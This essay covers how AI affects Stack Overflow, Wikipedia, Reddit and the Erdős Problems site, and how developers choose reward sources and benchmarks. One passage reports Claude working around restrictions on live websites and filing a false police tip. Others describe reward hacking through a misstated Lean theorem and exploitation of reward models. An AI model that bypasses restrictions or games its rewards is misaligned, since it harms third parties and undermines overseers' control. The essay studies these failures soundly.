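People who stayed also changed what they did. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) classified users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT. In the following year, people who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers. People who had mostly asked questions wrote more answers, but those answers read more like ChatGPT's and the questioners accepted a smaller share of them. Some of the change in activity would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for one unusually busy or one-sided year tend to be closer to average in the next, but that wouldn't explain why the answers came to resemble a chatbot's.

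The evidence is weakest for the last part of the loop, in which the loss of public data harms later models. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warned in 2024 that a shortage of new public data would limit future models. Since then, models have become far better at programming, even though new questions on Stack Overflow have nearly stopped. Model developers can also train on code, documentation, users' conversations and rewards from software tests. The shortage could still matter for new tools with little documentation. Researchers could check this by testing models on similarly documented software released before and after the drop in questions.

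### The 2024 protest

Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in 2023 over the company's policy on machine-written posts, and that October the company laid off 28% of its staff, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026). In May 2024 the company announced a partnership that gave OpenAI access to the site's questions and answers. Stack Overflow said the deal would help it keep reinvesting in its community.

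Some Stack Overflow users tried to delete their answers and, when they couldn't, replaced them with protest messages. One said in a comment quoted by ITPro that moderators had restored the text within an hour and suspended the account for seven days. The moderators' reasoning was that posts are part of a collective work and can be removed only in exceptional cases, according to The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024). Stack Overflow also pointed to its terms, under which contributors license their posts to it "perpetually and irrevocably". Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, put the number of protesters in the "low hundreds", according to ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit*.

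The protest edits could hardly have kept the answers from OpenAI. Many people already had snapshots of the site, and Stack Overflow publishes posts under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy them if they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. If the edits had stayed up, they would mainly have hurt programmers looking for help. But the users had a real grievance, because they had given their work to other programmers and then learned that Stack Overflow could sell access to it without asking them.

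Stack Overflow now depends less on its public site and sells data licenses and business software. In a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that its critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. In its 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. The company also says that developers use the site to check AI answers, which is plausible, since the number of new questions doesn't measure how much people read the site. But people can only check an answer there if somebody has written about the subject, which is less and less likely for recent software.

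### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has lost far less. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025), Lyu, Siderius and colleagues studied 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020. They had GPT-3.5 write an article for each title, then separated the real articles that were similar to the model's version from those that weren't. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the similar articles should have done worse than the others after ChatGPT's release.

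The evidence is clearer for views than for edits. Among articles up to six months old, the similar ones got about 29,000 fewer views and about seven fewer edits a month relative to the others. The estimate for edits has a standard error of 3.7, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 14 fewer edits to slightly above zero. The abstract overstates the result when it describes "a greater decline in editing and viewership". Activity on the similar articles barely changed, and the gap opened mainly because the other articles gained views and edits. The study ends in November 2023, which may be too early to show how editors respond to a loss of readers.

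In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024 and attributed the trend to generative AI and AI search summaries, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*. The fall became visible only after the foundation improved its bot detection. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that a surge of visits from Brazil in May 2025 had turned out to be bots posing as people. The foundation's chart shows revised figures only from April 2025, so if disguised bots were already inflating the 2024 figures, the true fall is smaller than 8%.

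Wikipedia has no advertising, so it doesn't directly lose money when it loses a reader, but its donors and new editors come from its readers. In June 2026, co-founder Jimmy Wales called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster" in an interview reported in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (Kitson, 2026).

### What automated requests cost

AI developers' crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, impose a more direct cost. A crawler's request is, on average, more expensive for the Wikimedia Foundation to serve than a person's, according to *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). When many people read the same article, a nearby data center keeps a copy and serves it at lower cost. Crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone reads, so more of their requests go to the main data center. Bots accounted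 for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the expensive traffic to the main data center.

Crawlers also download images and videos, and the bandwidth Wikimedia used for these files grew by 50% from January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. This left less spare capacity when former US president Jimmy Carter died that December. Many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour, slowing the site for some readers.

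A volunteer who writes as HaeB argued in the comments that the foundation was partly to blame. The foundation asks developers to download Wikipedia's text as a single file, which puts little strain on the servers, but it had offered no such file for its image collection for over a decade. HaeB also worried that blocking bulk downloads would end the "right to fork", volunteers' freedom to copy everything and start again elsewhere, which protects them if they lose trust in the foundation. Mueller replied that crawlers also scrape material that is available in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site.

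The foundation's rules from April 2025 limit each downloader of media files to 25 megabits per second. Pew Research Center puts the text and files behind Wikipedia's articles at about 775 terabytes. Downloading a complete copy at that speed would take almost eight years, so HaeB's concern is a practical one.

Wikimedia Enterprise sells faster and more reliable access. In January 2026, the foundation announced agreements with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, which are mainly paying for delivery because the text is free for anyone to reuse. Wales said in June that AI companies should "pay their fair share" of server costs, and that Wikipedia was starting to block those that misbehave.

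### Reddit's licenses and the value of a vote

Reddit has more to sell, because it doesn't let companies copy its posts in bulk without permission. Its deals with Google and OpenAI helped it raise money before it went public in March 2024. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had trained on its content without authorization. PPC Land reports that in one quarter Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing and $549 million from advertising, so licensing made up about 6% of the two combined. Reddit's executives have considered whether supplying Google is still worthwhile now that Google sends it fewer visitors.

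Chatbots don't seem to have reduced activity on Reddit as much as on Stack Overflow, according to earlier research cited by Han and colleagues. This is probably because many people go to Reddit to talk to each other, not only to get an answer.

That reputation for honest human opinion and Gemini's frequent citations of Reddit threads make the site a tempting target for covert advertising. A company can praise its product from accounts that pose as customers, then buy upvotes to keep the praise near the top of a thread, where readers and chatbots are more likely to find it. If a developer later turns the votes into preference pairs, those pairs will label the advertisement as the better answer.

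It is hard to say how common this is. The developer Pieter Levels complained in August 2026 that promotional bots had taken over Reddit, according to 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), but he was not reporting a measurement. Outsiders can't easily count bought votes because Reddit doesn't publish who voted for what. X, by contrast, publishes the ratings behind Community Notes.

Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University and helps moderate Reddit's history forum AskHistorians, told the Associated Press in 2024 that volunteer moderators had to decide whether to allow or ban a growing number of machine-written comments. She saw "a real risk" that these comments would eventually push people out. AskHistorians and the science forum AskScience have banned AI submissions.

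### From polite requests to blocks and prices

Websites traditionally use a file called robots.txt to ask certain crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages, but a crawler can ignore the request. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) tracked how quickly these requests spread after ChatGPT appeared, across 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. Within a year, new restrictions covered more than 5% of all the text in C4, one of those sets, and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources.

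Since then, more sites have begun to enforce their limits on crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. It also started testing pay per crawl, which quotes a price when a crawler requests a page and delivers the page only if the crawler's operator agrees to pay. Practice still varies widely, and most fact-checking organizations still let AI crawlers in.

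Charging per page could earn a site more from chatbots that look up its pages while answering than from developers who copy them for training. Suppose Stack Overflow charged a tenth of a cent for each of its roughly 24 million questions. A developer could copy them all once for $24,000 and train on the copy for years, but a chatbot's operator would have to pay each time the chatbot looked up a page.

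Blocking also lowers the average quality of the text that developers can still collect for free if careful publishers shut crawlers out and propagandists don't. The Pravda network, for example, would gain nothing by blocking crawlers. On subjects that few reliable sources cover, blocking by those sources could even create the kind of data void that such networks fill.

### Who is shut out

A rule that blocks all crawlers also blocks those that have nothing to do with selling AI. Longpre and colleagues warned that the new restrictions would affect academic and noncommercial work. A site may also block an archive because AI companies can take the site's pages from the archive's copy. Reddit gave this reason in August 2025 when it said it would stop the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which preserves old versions of web pages, from saving most of Reddit.

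Much of what is known about Stack Overflow's decline depends on open access. The question counts come from a free public database, and both del Rio-Chanona and colleagues and Kim and colleagues downloaded years of posts from the Internet Archive. The Chinese site offered no such copy, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had to scrape its posts. They left the site out of their analysis of experts and beginners because they lacked data on its users' experience. If more sites close their records, outsiders will find it harder to measure AI's effect on them.

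Prices also favor large AI companies, which can afford to license data that universities and startups can't. These large companies also see their users' questions, including many that people would once have posted in public. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues worry that this advantage will grow as open data becomes scarcer.

### Whether payment reaches the people who do the work

Charging AI companies is easiest to justify when the money covers costs they impose. Wikimedia's engineers spend time blocking crawlers that could otherwise go to helping readers and editors, and the servers cost money to run. Revenue from Wikimedia Enterprise can help cover these costs without paying editors, who benefit indirectly because they need a working site.

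Stack Overflow is a much less encouraging example. It made its deal with OpenAI in 2024, and new questions fell by 73% the following year. The deal probably didn't cause much of that fall, but the revenue evidently didn't prevent it. People who answered questions there got points and recognition, which could help them find a job. A license fee paid to the company doesn't replace those rewards, and it can make volunteers feel used, as the protest showed.

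AI companies usually sign contracts with those who control access to a record, who are seldom the people who wrote it. Reddit, for example, licenses comments that volunteers write and moderate. Paid fact-checkers often get nothing either, because very few of their organizations have a formal agreement with an AI company.

If Stack Overflow paid volunteers directly by sharing its license fees according to upvotes, people would have a reason to trade votes and post machine-written answers in bulk. The curl project had to end its bug bounty because the money attracted invented reports. It might be safer to pay for work that volunteers find tedious, such as removing spam and checking whether old answers still hold, and to let the volunteers decide which work qualifies.

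## Choosing and looking after a source of rewards

Developers can spare volunteers some of this trouble by deciding carefully what to take from an artifact. They can take questions, such as a list of unsolved problems, and grade the answers some other way, or they can take the grades, as when forum votes decide which answer earns a higher reward. Bad grades do more harm than bad questions, which mostly waste the attempts to answer them, because rewarding a wrong answer trains the model to produce more like it. SWE-bench takes both its questions and the tests that grade the answers from the same pull requests, which is why so many of the tests reject valid fixes.

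### What "open" means on the Erdős Problems site

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions and offered cash prizes for many of the answers. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, mainly for his own use. Bloom also worked out what Erdős had probably meant where the wording was unclear. By September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were open.

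"Open" there means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Somebody may still have published one, since the literature is huge and Erdős alone wrote over 1,000 papers. The label is useful to a mathematician looking for a problem to work on, who will search the literature anyway, but it is poor evidence that a model's solution is new.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems, and it pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems. Many people took this to mean that GPT-5 had solved them itself, and Bloom had to explain publicly what his label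 meant.

Others made the same mistake later. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a model had solved Problem 333 by itself. Within hours another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini model, run on 700 problems listed as open, had solved four and found old solutions to nine others. A reward for moving problems from "open" to "solved" would therefore mainly have trained Gemini to search the literature.

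### Taking only the questions

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems from Bloom's site, chosen by Bloom, that he considered important and difficult. Each is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. A program called Comparator, rather than the site, grades the answers, and accepts only those that prove or disprove exactly the statement given. If one of the problems turned out to have an old solution, a model could get credit for copying it, but the proof would still be correct.

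The drawback of this certainty is that a model gets no credit for a correct proof it can't write in Lean. OpenAI's solution to one famous Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical English and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. In the benchmark's first run, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and four other models solved none. In some of the failed attempts, the model may have found a proof but been unable to write it in Lean.

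Bloom's site has changed a good deal since AI companies took an interest in it. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where amateurs and leading mathematicians began working together. He used ChatGPT to write code for the site, but he doesn't use AI to collect or transcribe the problems. In a December 2025 discussion, *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*, he said he wanted the site to remain a "purely human benchmark". He suspected that this would also benefit models trained on the site.

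AI tools have made the site more accurate. They helped move about 100 problems to the "solved" column in the months after October 2025, mostly by finding old papers. But Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying because AI can solve them. These effects come from people using AI and didn't depend on anyone training a model on the site.

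### Checking 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that another 14 needed repairs and notes that this is normal in advanced mathematics.

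About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, though none of the three withdrawn ones did. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, explains that Lean verifies that a proof establishes a particular statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

The post illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Two lines of Lean seem to state the theorem but are false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A model rewarded for proving or disproving that statement could earn the reward by giving the zeros as a counterexample. A developer who uses Lean as a grader should therefore set the statement in advance, as Epoch AI does, so that the model can't substitute an easier one.

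OpenAI's release contained a milder form of this problem. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Xena had no reason to expect the other statements to be wrong, but by mid-November nobody had systematically checked them all.

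How long this takes depends on whether the definitions already exist. The formal version of one major result in the release, about the Riemann zeta function, takes nine lines because it uses a definition from Mathlib, a library that human experts check carefully. A formal statement of another famous problem, the Hodge conjecture, needs over 10,000 lines of new definitions. Machine checking saves a great deal of work on proofs, but people still have to check the definitions. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to write mathematics in Lean, but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

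Running the check can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and the blog's author couldn't compile it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Public and private tests

Few subjects have an automatic checker like Lean, so most benchmarks rely on an answer key, which models can memorize if it is public. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from a programming contest site but none of ten recent ones.

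One proposal is to keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules, and the design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works roughly like this. A developer who can't see the questions has to improve the model generally instead of preparing it for those questions.

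Keeping test questions secret is harder with models than with students. To test a model that runs on a company's servers, the tester has to send the company every question, and the company may store them. A private test therefore regularly needs new questions, which somebody has to pay for.

Secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust a test's owner. The US standards agency NIST keeps its face recognition test data secret, often even after an evaluation ends, but it has no product to sell. Scale AI runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to AI developers, so its tests could resemble the data its customers bought. Outsiders who can't see the questions can't rule this out, and they can't find bad questions either. OpenAI's reviewers could identify the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified because those tests were public.

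Truong and colleagues argue that rating formulas should be private because developers can exploit Chatbot Arena's public one, but elsewhere they call for public scoring criteria. Publishing the formula seems better, because critics of Arena needed it to work out how private testing inflated scores. A benchmark's owner could also publish each set of questions after retiring it, so that outsiders can check its quality without spoiling the current test.

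### Cut-off dates and canary strings

An easier way to protect against contamination is to test a model only on questions whose answers appeared after its training data ends. All 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős were unsolved in August 2026. By October 29, people and models had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A model with newer training data might have seen those solutions, so Epoch AI can leave out the 17 solved problems and compare all models on the remaining 51.

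The test then gets smaller and harder over time. If a later model is as good as GPT-6 Astra but was trained on solutions to the two problems Astra solved in the first run, both might score zero on the remaining problems. A cut-off date also can't help when an answer is older than anyone realizes, as with Problem 333.

A *canary string* is a unique series of characters that a benchmark's authors put in every file so that developers can find and remove those files from their training data. If a model can complete the string from memory, it has probably trained on one of the files. Canaries take almost no effort to add, but developers have to choose to filter for them, and the filter misses any copy or paraphrase that leaves the string out. OpenAI recommends using both canaries and password protection for published datasets. Neither measure covers ordinary documents that happen to contain an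 answer, such as Django's release notes.

### Frozen copies and live websites

With a frozen snapshot, the same answer gets the same reward every time, and nobody can edit the source during training. But it also preserves mistakes. A developer who copied the Erdős site in September 2025 would still have at least ten solved problems marked "open", long after Bloom corrected them. Developers should record the date of each copy, replace it on a schedule, and drop items that maintainers have since corrected.

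A live source is more current, but a model may find the answer there or change something on it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident.

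Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Suspending access is a sensible default for training too, because reinforcement learning involves far more attempts than a test, and a model rewarded for a trick will try it again. If the source were Wikipedia or a forum, volunteers would have to clean up after the model.

A model can work offline and still consult sources. In FrontierMath Erdős, the model has no network access but can search a snapshot of 476,000 mathematics papers. The papers go up to 2022, so it can't use newer results. To test whether an agent can edit an article or fill in a form, a developer can build a replica of the website, but the replica takes effort to maintain and won't behave exactly like the original.

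### Several sources and a stopping point

Combining sources helps only to the extent that their errors differ. If one source has an error variance of 4, an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 0.6 under the selection formula. Averaging four such sources with unrelated errors cuts the variance to 1 and raises the expected quality of an answer with the same score to 1.5.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 2.5 and the expected quality is 0.86. Adding more sources of the same kind could never raise the expected quality above 1.0. Sources often share errors. For example, websites copy Wikipedia, and reward models trained on the same ratings tend to give high scores to the same things. A forum's votes combined with a proof checker would probably be more useful than votes from four forums.

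Developers can also limit how hard they optimize, because continuing to optimize against a flawed reward eventually makes answers worse. To choose a stopping point, they need a measure that the training doesn't reward, such as regular human review of a small sample. Chen, Asai and colleagues used general benchmarks for this. The exact stopping point may not matter much. On the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2, stopping at d = 2 instead of the peak at 2.5 loses only 4% of the gain.

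### Tasks written by paid experts

Developers can avoid using volunteers' records by paying people to write tasks. For one set of very hard mathematics questions, the writers signed nondisclosure agreements and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email. They each earned $7,500 per question that the model o4-mini couldn't solve, Scientific American reported.

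Paying for questions that o4-mini fails attracts hard questions, but it also selects for that model's particular weaknesses. A different model of equal ability would probably do better on the same questions, so a benchmark built this way shouldn't be used to rank o4-mini against other models. Paying for questions that several models fail would reduce the problem.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems whose answers a purpose-built program can check. Epoch AI sells access to these programs to anyone, and most of its costs are payments to the mathematicians who write the problems and programs. For work that no program can check, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark has experts write the tasks and trained reviewers judge the results. OpenAI calls this "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary".

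### What developers owe maintainers

Consent is difficult to establish because the members of a community rarely all agree. Before its October release, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. They instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose members accept no payment and will advise any AI company. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) complained that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done" and pointed out that AGMAI's first statement had advised companies not to test advanced problems on internal models.

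Anyone can work on a published problem without permission, but checking results and supplying more data take up the time of a record's maintainers. A developer who wants that help should ask before publishing hundreds of results that need checking. Epoch AI's arrangement with Bloom is a better model. He chose the problems and reviewed the Lean statements that Epoch AI had generated, so he knew how his work would be used in the benchmark.

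Developers who profit from a record should help pay for its upkeep, preferably in ways that don't reward volume. They should also report the errors they find in a form that maintainers can check quickly. Bloom can confirm that an old paper solves a problem by reading the relevant page, while a 150-page proof from a stranger could take weeks to check. This may be why literature searches have improved his site so much. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains the rules for revising and citing the papers in its release, but outsiders still have to find many of the remaining mistakes.

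Machine-written work can take an enormous amount of checking. In the first round of First Proof, a test on research-level mathematics, AI models solved "maybe eight" problems but produced thousands of pages of garbage, according to a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Developers should therefore check such work themselves before sending it to volunteers, and limit how much they send.

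Some platforms now enforce such limits. X lets AI writers submit more notes only if raters have found their earlier ones helpful. The preprint server arXiv can suspend authors for a year if their papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations of papers that don't exist (CERN Courier, 2026). The threat of suspension gives authors a reason to check AI output, but moderators still have to find the evidence.

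### Comparing two candidate sources

A developer who wants to train a model to correct false claims on social media could use fact-checkers' verdicts, copied on a fixed date, or have Community Notes volunteers rate the model's drafts.

| | Copied verdicts | Fresh ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Main errors | Reward lucky guesses | Miss many accurate notes |
| Cost of manipulation | High, since someone must mislead a fact-checker before the copy date | Lower, since anyone who can join with enough accounts can vote |
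| Independence from the model | Good for claims newer than its training data | Good if raters don't rely on chatbots |
| Burden on maintainers | Almost none for the copying | At least ten ratings per draft |

Balancing true and false claims in the training pool would make lucky guesses much less common. The ratings' main flaw is a different kind of error and is harder to fix, because even an accurate note needs agreement from both sides.

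Manipulating the ratings requires accounts that the algorithm places on both sides, so it is harder than ordinary vote-buying but probably easier than deceiving a professional fact-checker. A model may remember fact-checkers' older verdicts from pretraining, but there are enough new ones to avoid this problem. Fact-checkers tagged about 7,600 articles a month in early 2025, roughly as many as the OpenFC team needed for all its reinforcement learning.

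The difference in burden is much larger. A training run of 400 steps with 512 drafts per step would produce 204,800 drafts, about three times the number of notes people write in a month. Rating each draft ten times would take about two million ratings. Volunteers couldn't keep up, so the developer would have to train a reward model on their ratings of a small share of the drafts and use it to grade the rest. The model being trained to write drafts could then learn to exploit the reward model.

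The verdicts are therefore the better reward, and the ratings are more useful as an occasional check. Ten ratings on each of 300 drafts, or 3,000 in all, would measure the share of drafts that raters find helpful to within about six percentage points. Any developer other than X would need X's permission to run this check. The developer should also pay the fact-checkers, since their 7,600 new verdicts a month keep the training claims newer than what the model has memorized.
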